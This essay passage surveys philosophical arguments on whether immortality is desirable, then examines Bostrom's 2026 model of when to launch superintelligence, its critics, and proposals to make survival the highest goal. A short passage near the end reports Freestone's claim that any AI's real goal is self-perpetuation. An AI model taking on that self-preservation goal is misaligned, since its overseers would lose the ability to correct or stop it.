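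Gorman replies that pleasure is not enough, because people get bored once something stops interesting them. A film is no worse at the hundredth viewing, but the viewer has run out of new ways to think about it. This is convincing for films but less so for a swim on a hot day, which hardly anybody expects to be different from the last one. Williams could also reply that wanting a swim if I am alive next August does not give me a reason to be alive then. That is probably true for many people, but Williams's argument requires it to be true of everyone, and for some it may not be.

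A better reply to step 4 is that some projects never end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to understand how the universe works. Gorman, who defends much of Williams's argument, accepts two such examples. A painter can produce her best picture yet and want to do so again the next morning. A man who wants to do one good deed a day will never run out of good deeds to do, because other people keep needing different things. But Gorman doubts that a musician could stay interested for ever by learning newly invented instruments, because a new instrument, such as a trumpet with a slightly longer bell, may not be very interesting.

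The painter is the weaker example, because her improvements might become too small to notice after 10,000 years. The man who does good deeds depends on the world rather than on his own talent, but he would still need to care about other people's troubles after hearing several million of them.

Forgetting might also help. Gorman supposes that somebody could take up the piano again after 1,000 years with the excitement of a beginner. But people tend to remember what mattered most to them, and that may be what they would need to forget. An intelligent immortal could also work out that she had probably learned the piano before and got bored with it. Some people would find this discouraging, and others would not mind.

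The role of memory also weakens a mathematical argument for Williams's view. If a human brain can be in only a finite number of states, an endless life must eventually repeat itself exactly, which seems tedious. But a brain that returned exactly to an earlier state would have no memory of having been there before, so the repetition itself could not bore the person.

Gorman concludes that Williams was wrong that everyone would become bored. Whether a person did would depend on whether she had at least one inexhaustible interest, or could again enjoy things she suspected she had exhausted. This conclusion is much weaker than the one Williams wanted, but it is still uncomfortable for anyone who is sure they would never become bored.

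### From desires to values

Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, thinks both sides have paid too much attention to desires. He sees a problem with Williams's description of Elina. If she has lost all her categorical desires, by Williams's standard the bored woman is no longer Elina, and Elina herself never got bored. If she still has those desires but they no longer move her, having a categorical desire is not enough to give someone a reason to live. Something else must explain why some desires matter to a person and others don't.

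He suggests that the missing element is what a person values. On his account, someone who values a watch thinks it is good, cares what happens to it, sees reasons to care and wants to look after it. This matters for step 4 because the desire to own the watch should end once you own it, but valuing it usually begins then. The same is true of a marriage. Mitchell-Yellin describes a woman in her eighties, married since she was 18, who holds her husband's hand in a hospice and wants to be sure he feels no pain. She got the marriage she wanted more than 60 years ago and still cares about it.

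The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun objects that people have a limited capacity to engage even with things that keep their value. Mitchell-Yellin replies that people can still care about something when they seem indifferent to it. A father who is busy putting his children to bed may not mind a new scratch on his watch, but he will dig through the rubbish if he finds that he has thrown the watch away. This shows that a long period of indifference need not be permanent, but not that anyone's care would survive for 1,000 years. Mitchell-Yellin concedes that it is unclear what we can learn about immortal lives from mortal ones.

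He thinks the greater danger is losing what we value. He holds that a person cannot go on valuing something that no longer exists, though she may treasure the memory of it. Anyone who lived for thousands of years would outlive buildings, landscapes, professions and works of art, and perhaps most of the people she loved.

Elina's story fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Williams's. Everyone around her grew old and died, and she had to keep moving and hide who she was. Perhaps she became cold and indifferent because she was alone, and her long life harmed her only indirectly, by isolating her. We cannot tell from Čapek's play which explanation is right, because nobody else in it takes the potion. If two people did not age and each had a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying every year, they could expect about 700 years together before one of them died, if they stayed close.

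If Mitchell-Yellin is right, the prospects for a long life depend on what the world is like, which no theory of human psychology can settle. The world also produces new things to value. A woman who lost her home town to the sea could come to love another place, but only if she could change, and on Williams's argument too much change is as bad as too little.

### Becoming somebody else

According to step 5, I have no reason to want a future in which my character has changed completely. 1000-Word Philosophy replies that a toddler has good reason to live to adulthood, even though the adult will care about mortgages and politics instead of toy tractors. If it is good for the child to become that adult, it could be good for an adult to become someone just as different.

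Williams could reply that a toddler has not yet formed a character to lose. The example is also about what is good for the child, whereas his argument is about what a person has reason to want given her present aims. But adults change too. Mitchell-Yellin cites evidence that personality changes in significant and widespread ways over an ordinary life, and few people think of their younger selves as having died.

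The philosopher Aaron Smuts makes the same point about projects. He thinks Williams ignored the possibility that a person's categorical desires could evolve, with some fading as others take over. A woman might be a doctor in her first century, take up botany in her second because of an interest in medicines, and spend her third restoring forests, without ever having to start again from nothing. Williams came close to accepting this in a later essay, *Persons, Character, and Morality*. He wrote that a future beyond someone's present interests might interest that person again if they could see the series of changes leading to it.

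Mitchell-Yellin describes studies in which the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols tested which changes people think make someone a different person. They asked people to imagine meeting an acquaintance they had last seen 40 years earlier, at the age of 25. Respondents were most likely to call the acquaintance a different person if their moral character had changed, for instance if they had stopped caring about other people's suffering. Changes in memory, preferences or personality mattered less. Similarly, people were more likely to see a patient as essentially different after frontotemporal dementia, which often affects moral behaviour, than after Alzheimer's disease, which mainly affects memory.

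By this standard, the doctor who became a botanist would still be herself if she remained kind. But Nichols has since said that the answers probably concern how much someone has changed, not whether she has literally been replaced by someone else. They are also about other people, whereas step 5 is about what a person has reason to want for herself.

A more direct reply is that the ordinary wish for more life renews itself. A woman of 30 may feel nothing for the person she would be at 3,000, but if she always wanted the next 50 years, she would have a reason to go on living at every age. Even if Williams is right about what she should want at 30, he could be wrong that she would ever reach a point where life had nothing to offer her.

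### Whether a life needs an end

A separate objection to immortality is that our projects matter to us because our time is limited. On this view, people who could not die would lose much of what makes life valuable, even if they never ran out of interests or got bored.

Martha Nussbaum once defended this view, arguing in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) that removing all limits from life would bring about "the death of value as we know it". Courage is partly a way of facing death. Parents matter so much because their children would not survive without them, and justice is largely about sharing food and other things that people need to stay alive. She thought that human relationships would become as optional and playful as those of Homer's gods, who cannot die. She also believed that people work and love so intensely because they know they have only so many chances.

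Fischer answered Nussbaum in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* (1999), arguing that someone who could not die could still be brave in the face of terrible pain, disfigurement or the loss of people she loved. Her children could still be hurt, and a failed marriage could make her miserable for much longer than it could now. An immortal philosopher might still have to admit at a conference that she had published only one paper in a leading journal. Nussbaum has since abandoned the view that values such as courage depend on mortality.

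Samuel Scheffler makes a similar case in his book *Death and the Afterlife*. According to IEET's summary, he claims that scarcity of time is a condition of value in human life. We understand our lives as a series of stages, we work hard to avoid loss and injury, and we have to choose between projects because we cannot pursue them all. Scheffler believes people who lived for ever would lose this framework.

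In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler argues that it is reasonable to fear death, even though we need it to stay confident that what we do is worthwhile. He thinks this confidence depends more on other people surviving after our deaths than on our own survival. Metapsychology's review of his book *Death and the Afterlife* quotes his claim that humanity's survival matters more to us, at least in some respects, than our own.

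Some scarcity would remain without death, however. A father who misses his daughter's first steps cannot see them later, even if they both live for ever. An immortal who spends this evening with one friend cannot spend it with another, and the job she wants may go to someone else while she hesitates.

People who did not age would still die. If their risk of death were 1 in 1,400 every year, a woman who put off writing her novel for ten years would have about a 0.7% chance of dying before she began. An American of 60 today has about a 13% chance of dying within ten years. The risk of death would therefore give her much less reason to hurry than it gives older people now, and she might well waste more time. But plenty of people in their twenties work hard although they are very unlikely to die within ten years. They work because of exams, rent and rivals, but also because they know they will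 not be young for ever, and we don't know how much of their effort depends on that knowledge.

If Scheffler is right, his argument counts against a life that cannot end. It gives no reason to prefer a life of 80 years to one of 1,400, since both are finite.

### Where Williams and Nagel agree

Williams believed that death is usually an evil, because most people die with categorical desires that death prevents them from fulfilling. In his view a person can die too early or too late, and the argument about Elina concerns only people who die too late.

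Nagel (1970), in *Death*, explains the harm differently. He holds that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things that more life would have brought, not because being dead is unpleasant. Philosophers call this the deprivation account. Nagel points out that few people would think it a misfortune to be frozen for 300 years and then revived, apart from finding their friends gone and the world unfamiliar. Most would also see no advantage in living another 20 years in a coma before dying, because they want more conscious life.

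Epicurus would have objected that death cannot harm anyone, because as long as we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead we no longer exist to be harmed. Nagel replies with the case of an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him as contented as a well-fed baby. The man does not mind his condition, but something terrible has happened to him, and we see this only by comparing his life with the one he would have had. Nussbaum thought the example fell short because the injured man, unlike the dead, still exists. Fischer replies with the example of a woman whose daughter dies while trekking in the Himalayas. The mother, far away, dies of a heart attack five minutes later, before anyone could have told her. Fischer thinks the mother suffered a misfortune in those five minutes, although she could not have experienced any effect of it. He suggests that if distance in space does not prevent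 an event from harming her, distance in time need not either.

The Roman poet Lucretius asked why people should regret the endless time after they die when nobody regrets the endless time before they were born. Nagel answers that a person who dies at 40 could have lived longer, whereas anyone born much earlier would have been somebody else. He is not entirely satisfied with this reply, and considers Robert Nozick's fantasy of a world where people develop from spores that could have hatched thousands of years sooner. People in that world might regret being born late, but Nagel doubts they would feel the same way about it as they do about death.

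On Nagel's account, death is still bad when it comes at a normal age. He considers Keats's death in his twenties a greater loss than Tolstoy's at 82, but it does not follow that dying at 82, or even at 806, is a small loss. He allows that a limit that is normal for a species may not be a misfortune, as blindness is not one for a mole. But people know what death takes from them, whereas a mole has never experienced sight. He concludes that "a bad end is in store for us all" if there is no limit to how much life it would be good to have.

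That last claim is conditional, and Williams rejects the condition. The two philosophers can therefore agree about nearly every death that happens now. A woman who dies at 50 with children to raise loses good years (Nagel's reason) and leaves her most important desires unfulfilled (Williams's reason). They could even agree about Elina. If another 300 years would have been nothing but misery, death took nothing good from her, so the deprivation account gives no reason to call it bad.

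Nagel and Williams disagree about people who have lost their categorical desires but still enjoy ordinary days. Nagel believes that perceiving, thinking and experiencing things are good in themselves, enough to make life worth living even when it contains somewhat more bad than good. On his view, an old man who has no plans left but likes sitting in the sun would lose something by dying. If Williams is right in step 1, the man has no reason to go on. Nagel seems closer to the truth about this man, though sitting in the sun might not be enough to make a few thousand more years worth living.

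### What eighty years can tell us about a thousand

If long experience were enough to make people bored, we might expect to see some sign of it by old age. But the research that Walker cites against Singer's drug suggests that people are on average happiest in their later years. However, many of the Portuguese centenarians who did not want to live longer spoke of boredom. They also spoke of loneliness and dependence, so their boredom may have come from deafness, stiff joints and the deaths of friends rather than from running out of new experiences.

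Neither finding is much evidence about a life of 1,000 years in a young body. Besides having lived longer, old people are in worse health than young people, have usually stopped working and know that they don't have much time left. A woman of 75 may enjoy her grandchildren's visits partly because she cannot expect many more of them. Unhappy people may also die sooner, which would make the survivors look more contented than their generation as a whole.

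Even perfect data on people up to the age of 80 would not settle whether an endless life would stay worth living. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of developing the kind of boredom Williams describes. Only about 8% would develop it by the age of 80, and doctors might well mistake it for depression. By the age of 1,000, 63% of those still alive would have developed it, and by 5,000 more than 99%. If it never began before the age of 300, data from lives of ordinary length would not show it.

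Even if Williams is right that everybody would get bored eventually, many people who did not age might die in accidents first. If people had a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying each year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming permanently bored, about 58% would become bored before they died. If the yearly chance of boredom were 1 in 10,000, only 12% would.

Gorman concludes that someone could learn whether she could enjoy an endless life only by living far longer than anyone has. This counts against optimists who are sure that they would never be bored, because their evidence is a few decades of enjoying life. It counts equally against Williams, because his only example of someone who has lived for 300 years is a character in a play.

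### An endless life with a way out

Because nobody can know in advance how an endless life would turn out, Gorman treats the elixir as a gamble. Infinitely many good years would have infinite value, infinitely many years of hopeless boredom would have infinitely negative value, and an ordinary life would have some finite value, say 100. Gorman's version includes only the top and bottom rows of this table. The middle row shows what changes if people can stop.

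| Choice | If she would become permanently bored | If she would stay interested for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Take an elixir that makes death impossible | −∞ | ∞ |
| Take an elixir she can give up | The good years, minus the boredom before she stops | ∞ |
| Refuse the elixir | 100 | 100 |

Standard decision theory multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. That fails for the top row, whether the chance of boredom is one in two or one in a million, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Gorman doubts that decision theory can guide such a choice and recommends great caution.

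In the middle row, boredom can do only finite harm. Suppose a woman has 1,000 good years, spends ten years bored and then stops. If a good year counts as 1 and a bored year as −1, her life is worth 990, compared with 100 if she had refused the elixir. Refusing would be better only if boredom came early, or was so awful that a short period of it outweighed everything before it. For this kind of life, Williams's argument gives her a reason to want a way out but little reason to refuse the elixir. Many people who call death bad want no more than the option to live longer. Thinking Complete's *Is death bad?* (2018), for example, interprets the claim that death is bad as meaning that people would benefit from being able to postpone it, not that compulsory immortality would be good.

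Elina's case suggests that the option to die may not be enough. In the play, life no longer interests her and she could let the potion wear off, but she schemes to get the formula back because she is afraid to die. Other people might stay alive for the sake of their families, or because they kept hoping their interest would return. Some of them would be right to hope, so it would be hard for anyone to know when to stop.

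Ending an extended life might also take a long time. Real treatments for ageing would probably need repeating, so a person could give up living indefinitely by skipping the next one. If her body was then like that of a 40-year-old today and began to age normally, she could expect to live about another 41 years. She would have plenty of time to change her mind, and to find out whether having a deadline made her life interesting again.

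## Bostrom's 2026 calculation: maximising the years of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when people should launch a superintelligence if only the interests of people alive now count. It might kill everyone, but it might also develop medicine that ends ageing. He starts from life expectancy, which counts every year equally, including years that a person might find tedious or might never have wanted. He sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

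Bostrom compares the decision to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will probably kill him within months. He thinks humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

### The 97% threshold

In the simplest model, people launch superintelligence either now or never. If they never do, they have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. If the launch goes well, nobody ages and the average remaining life is 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

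(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or equivalently *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

Even a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone would slightly raise life expectancy, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years.

The general version also allows for changes in how good life is. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly hazard rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, launching is worthwhile when

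*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀)

If life also became twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom told a reader on the forum where he posted the paper that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". The choice makes little difference to this result, since 700 years would still give a threshold of 94%.

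### Waiting until AI is safer

People could also delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year, so a risk that starts at *p*₀ falls to *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*) after *t* years. Meanwhile, people keep dying at the old rate. Life expectancy with a launch after *t* years is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

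The first term is the average number of years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this level is about 19%. A risk of 20% would justify waiting eight months, and a risk of 50% would justify waiting 9.4 years. If research halved the risk every year, people should wait until it was about 3%, which would take less than five years from any starting point. If research cut the risk by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, since many would die during a long wait that made AI only a little safer. (For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years. A forum reader who re-ran the model found that it should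 be about 31.4.)

Some of these waits are short because the model gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That produces the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population, compared with 2.5% in the model. With the real death rate in the same formula, the wait of eight months becomes about 11 years. The exact wait would be slightly shorter, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged.

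### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom then makes three adjustments, each added to the one before. He discounts later years by 3% a year, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and assumes that each extra year adds less value than the last. The table shows how long people should wait in some of his cases.

| Risk at the start, and how fast it falls | Years only | With discounting | And life twice as good | And diminishing value |
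|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, by 10% a year | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 50%, by 1% a year | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 80%, by 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 50%, not at all | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Launch now |

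Discounting has a large effect because most of the 1,400 years are far away. By Bostrom's formulas, those years are worth only about as much as 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years without superintelligence are worth 18. If the only choice were between developing superintelligence now and never developing it, discounting would lower the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%. Doubling the quality of life after superintelligence would raise it to 72%.

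Launching immediately would not always be justified, however good life after the launch might be. If the risk falls by 10% a year and people discount the future at 3% a year, they should not launch while the risk is above 34%, because waiting makes them more likely to reach the better life.

For diminishing value, Bostrom uses a formula that economists apply to risk. If *x* is the discounted, quality-adjusted number of years, their value is

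*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.26, his middle setting, value grows in proportion to *x*^0.74, so doubling the years adds about two-thirds to their value. The threshold for now or never is then about 61%. The setting comes from studies of how people value length of life, but nobody knows whether the same curve would hold for lives lasting centuries.

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, and that long ones make sense only if the risk is very high and falls at an intermediate speed. But a modest delay can leave a lot of risk. Even with all three adjustments, people who faced an 80% risk that fell by 10% a year should launch when it reached 21%.

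### A short pause before the launch

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once researchers have a finished system to study and can use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, at 25% for another year, at 5% or 10% for five more years, and at 2% after that. The best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely.

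Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's results last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed progress would slow down. A brief pause is sensible if progress really is fast at first and then slows, but the precise lengths only reflect his assumptions.

In another version, researchers do not know how dangerous the system is and test it repeatedly. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could push development to the military or to less careful countries, or that a temporary ban could become permanent.

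### Who benefits from an early launch

The best launch date for one person may be bad for another. A man of 85 could easily die during a ten-year delay, while a healthy student would probably live to benefit from the safer AI. People who are ill or poor also have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worse off would favour an earlier launch. Lewis used the same kind of priority to argue for shorter lives and more people, but he counted people who might never be born, whom Bostrom leaves out.

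If people with less life get priority, who comes first depends on how life is counted. Bostrom rejects the view that a person is better off just for having already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he does not think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it.

He also considers a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond 70 is not much better than reaching it. This view would make the best launch date significantly later, because young people could lose most of a full life in a failed launch and would gain less from a successful one. Bostrom thinks the view is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds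 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that sick old people value the coming year, but weak evidence of how much anyone would value life after 400 years.

### The threshold for people who want fewer years

Bostrom's formal models make later years count for less, but none of them covers a person who wants to live to a certain age and no longer. The table shows how the 97% threshold changes with what a person wants, using the example of a woman of 40 who expects to live to 80 without superintelligence. The rows after the first are illustrations and do not come from Bostrom's paper. They leave out discounting and treat all the years she wants as equally good. The last three rows also assume that a successful launch would let her reach the age she wants.

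| What she values | Value without superintelligence | Value with it | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equally | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| The square root of the number of years | 6.3 | 37.4 | 83% |
| Years up to 120 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Years up to 90 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
| Years up to 80 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

The median American wants to live to 90, so the 20% figure may fit more Americans than the 97% figure, though the ages people name depend heavily on the question asked. The table shows how much the 97% figure depends on wanting all 1,400 years. It doesn't measure what risk people would actually accept.

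A forum reader argued that only a scattered minority wants to live for centuries, and asked whether any version of the model gave life extension almost no value. Bostrom's general formula allows for this. If superintelligence left lifespans unchanged but made life twice as good, people should still accept a risk of up to 50%. The woman who wants to live to 90 would accept up to 60% if all her years after the launch were twice as good. For people like her, the case for launching would depend more on improving life than on extending it.

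Attitudes to risk also matter. With Bostrom's middle setting for diminishing value and no discounting, a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. If she would accept only 10%, the same kind of curve, fitted to that answer, implies that she would accept up to about 42% for 1,400 years.

### Children and the survival of the world

In a comment on Bostrom's forum post, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of good years leaves out things people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

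In the paper, Bostrom had considered people's love for their relatives. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but a young man might prefer an earlier one so that his parents survive to see it, and Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. He replied to Kulveit that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it. He agreed that people want humanity to survive, but said this belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write.

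The cancelling works only for people already alive. If everybody dies, a woman who hopes for children will never have them, and nobody's love for their parents offsets that loss. Some women at high risk of breast cancer put fertility ahead of a larger cut in their own risk, which suggests that this kind of loss can matter a great deal.

Forum readers disagreed about how much people care about later generations. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste to remain safe for hundreds of years, and that any politician would call the end of humanity a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

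Even a limited concern for the future would change the results. Another reader re-ran the model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best date for people who care only about themselves is eight months away and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up 10% leaves them with 1,008 years and lets them wait 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%. If they gave up half their life expectancy, the delay would be at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's basic timing model.

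Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers the decision from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. As Bostrom summarises its rule, people should wait as long as each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk of extinction from other dangers that year. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and research cuts the remaining risk from AI by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk from AI is about 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. Deaths from ageing do not count, because humanity survives them. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent, and worried that people who valued mainly their own survival should accept even more.

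### Other ways to live longer

A commenter on the forum complained that Bostrom had examined AI safety in great detail but had not estimated how likely medicine was to defeat ageing without superintelligence. The paper does examine what would happen if medicine succeeded. If the annual death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, people would lose much less by waiting. In one scenario with an 80% risk, the best pause grows from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 with a lower discount rate. However, the main results assume no such breakthrough.

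If people alive now have a 20% chance of getting 1,400 years from ordinary medicine, their life expectancy without superintelligence is 312 years, and the 97% threshold falls to 78%. With a 50% chance, the threshold falls to 49%. These calculations are also not from the paper.

In his replies, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a reason to wait. He thought there was some chance that existing cryonics methods already worked, but few people used them. Longevity medicine had progressed slowly, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He pointed out that a long delay would leave people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters.

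Other critics questioned the outcomes in the model. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch gives everyone a long life, but life-extending treatment might reach only the rich. He also treats death as the worst result, whereas some readers feared that a few powerful people would use superintelligence to dominate everyone else for ever. Either possibility would lower the level of risk worth taking.

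### The risk of taking the figure as advice

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström fears that politicians and AI companies will use Bostrom's paper to justify rushing. He thinks that the paper's focus on people alive today lets Bostrom disown its conclusions when critics attack them. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

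Häggström believes that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This concern would remain even if Bostrom's calculation were perfect. Unlike a patient, who can refuse surgery, a person who wants only 90 years of life cannot refuse a launch that other people choose. When Kulveit raised a similar worry about the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that one can work out what a choice would mean for people's interests without deciding who should make it.

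Bostrom concedes in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the forum post he advises against fixating on the numbers, and in the comments he says he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but sees it as one part of a more complex ethics. Kulveit predicted that people would still quote the paper to argue for speeding up AI, and Bostrom called that plausible. Some of his wording makes it more likely. For example, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this depends on whose interests count.

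Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader objected that killing 97% of people to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years would then score the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find such an exchange monstrous, even though it would leave survivors. Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores how years are distributed, and that killing people on purpose may be worse than allowing a risky technology to go ahead. He added that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, because the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions.

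### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighed the risk of extinction against a different benefit, faster economic growth. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones studies how long a planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing should keep using AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value.

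Suppose, for example, that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and that the growth ends when people stop using AI. A year of life is currently worth 6 units of wellbeing, and 10% more income initially adds about 0.1 units.

If every 10% rise in income adds about 0.1 units to the value of a year of life, another year of AI is worth its 1% extinction risk until a year of life is worth 10 units, when the expected loss (1% of 10) equals the gain. Reaching that point takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about 33%. If extra income loses its value faster, so that a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c* units, where *c* is income compared with today's, that value can never exceed 7. People should then stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

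Bostrom reports that Jones's planner tolerates a much higher total risk of extinction if AI also reduces death rates. This is because extra years do not lose their value in the way extra income does. A rich person may have little use for another car but still want another healthy decade. If people wanted to live to 90 and no longer, most of that extra tolerance would disappear, and Jones's answer would again depend mainly on how much they valued becoming richer.

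## Goals that maximise the survival of sapient beings

Bostrom's model counts only years of life, but he regards it as just one part of ethics. A few writers go further and make survival the highest goal. In *The end of dogma*, a draft book on morality without religion, Akritidis argues that "immortality trumps all other considerations". He defines immortality as "survival ad infinitum of our kind", where "our kind" can mean anything from one person to the whole universe. In his view, people treat happiness, love, justice and freedom as ends in themselves only because these things once helped their ancestors live long enough to have children.

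Akritidis starts from the fact that beings which do nothing to survive die out. He accepts that this does not prove anyone ought to pursue survival, but he offers survival as a goal that people with very different beliefs might agree on, since nearly everyone fears death and wants the people they love to keep living.

In a forum post about AI, Jamie Freestone claims that if anything deserves to be called a goal, it is self-perpetuation. He argues that an organism's other behaviours either help it persist or tend to disappear. He thinks the same must be true of AI, because a system built to make paperclips has to keep running to make any. He admits that the claim is tautological, since it amounts to saying that things that fail to persist do not last.

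Freestone is right that nobody can pursue an aim without existing, but people need to survive only until they achieve it. A woman who drowns while saving her son from a river gets what she wanted most. Freestone himself mentions parasites so virulent that they wipe out their hosts and themselves. People also evolved many desires besides staying alive.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has proposed goals of this kind for AI. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said people should do whatever will "maximize the probable light cone of consciousness and intelligence", by which he seems to mean how far minds spread through space and time. He also wants to increase "the probable lifespan of intelligence". He expects human intelligence will eventually make up less than 1% of the total, though he wants humans to be "along for the ride". *Elon Musk Wants to Turn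 AI Into a Cosmic Religion*, a Gizmodo article, describes another version, in which AI would maximise "neurotransmitter tonnage". Gizmodo takes this to mean the total amount of human consciousness, satisfaction or meaningful life.

These goals differ. The lifespan of intelligence is a length of time, tonnage is a quantity, and "our kind" could survive as a single person who never dies.

### Five things to count

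Maximising the survival of sapient beings could mean maximising any of at least five quantities. The choice of quantity affects how a population of 1 billion people who live 100 years each compares with one of 100 million people who live 1,000 years each.

| What the goal counts | 1 billion people living 100 years | 100 million people living 1,000 years | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining years of people alive now | Depends on who is alive now | Depends on who is alive now | Undecided |
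| Average lifespan | 100 years | 1,000 years | 100 million people |
| Total life-years | 100 billion | 100 billion | Equal |
| Number of lives | 1 billion | 100 million | 1 billion people |
| Chance that some sapient life exists far in the future | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided |

Bostrom's model counts only the remaining years of people alive now, so it cannot rank two populations of future people. If the 100 million were alive today and the billion were not, the 100 million would rank higher because only their years would count.

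We also cannot tell from the number of people and their lifespans whether sapient life will exist in the far future. If a planet had room for 10 million people at a time, either population would fill it for 10,000 years and might then die out. A billion people might produce a wider range of ideas for dealing with disasters, and Akritidis thinks species survive through this kind of diversity. But he also expects people who could live for centuries to take more interest in the distant future. To choose between the two populations, he would need to know which effect was larger.

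The tie in total life-years disappears if each life has to be long or good enough before it adds anything. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains a view of this kind, called critical-level utilitarianism. If *u* is a person's lifetime wellbeing and *c* is the critical level, the value of a population is the sum over everyone in it:

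*V* = Σ (*u* − *c*)

Suppose that each year is worth one unit and the critical level is 50. The billion people then have a value of 50 billion and the 100 million have a value of 95 billion. Any critical level above zero favours the longer lives, because the larger population has to pay the charge ten times as often. At a critical level of 120, the billion people would have a value of minus 20 billion, which is worse than if nobody existed, even though all of them enjoyed their lives. (The rule that fitted the majorities in the British survey, which counted only the years beyond 100, has the same form with a critical level of 100.)

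A survival goal also needs a rule for who counts. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of minds running on computers, which were copied long ago from human brains and have much the same psychology. Many people would not regard that as extinction in the usual sense. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is might object if these minds gradually became unrecognisable, while someone who cares mainly about good values governing the future might accept even very strange descendants, as long as they had changed for good reasons.

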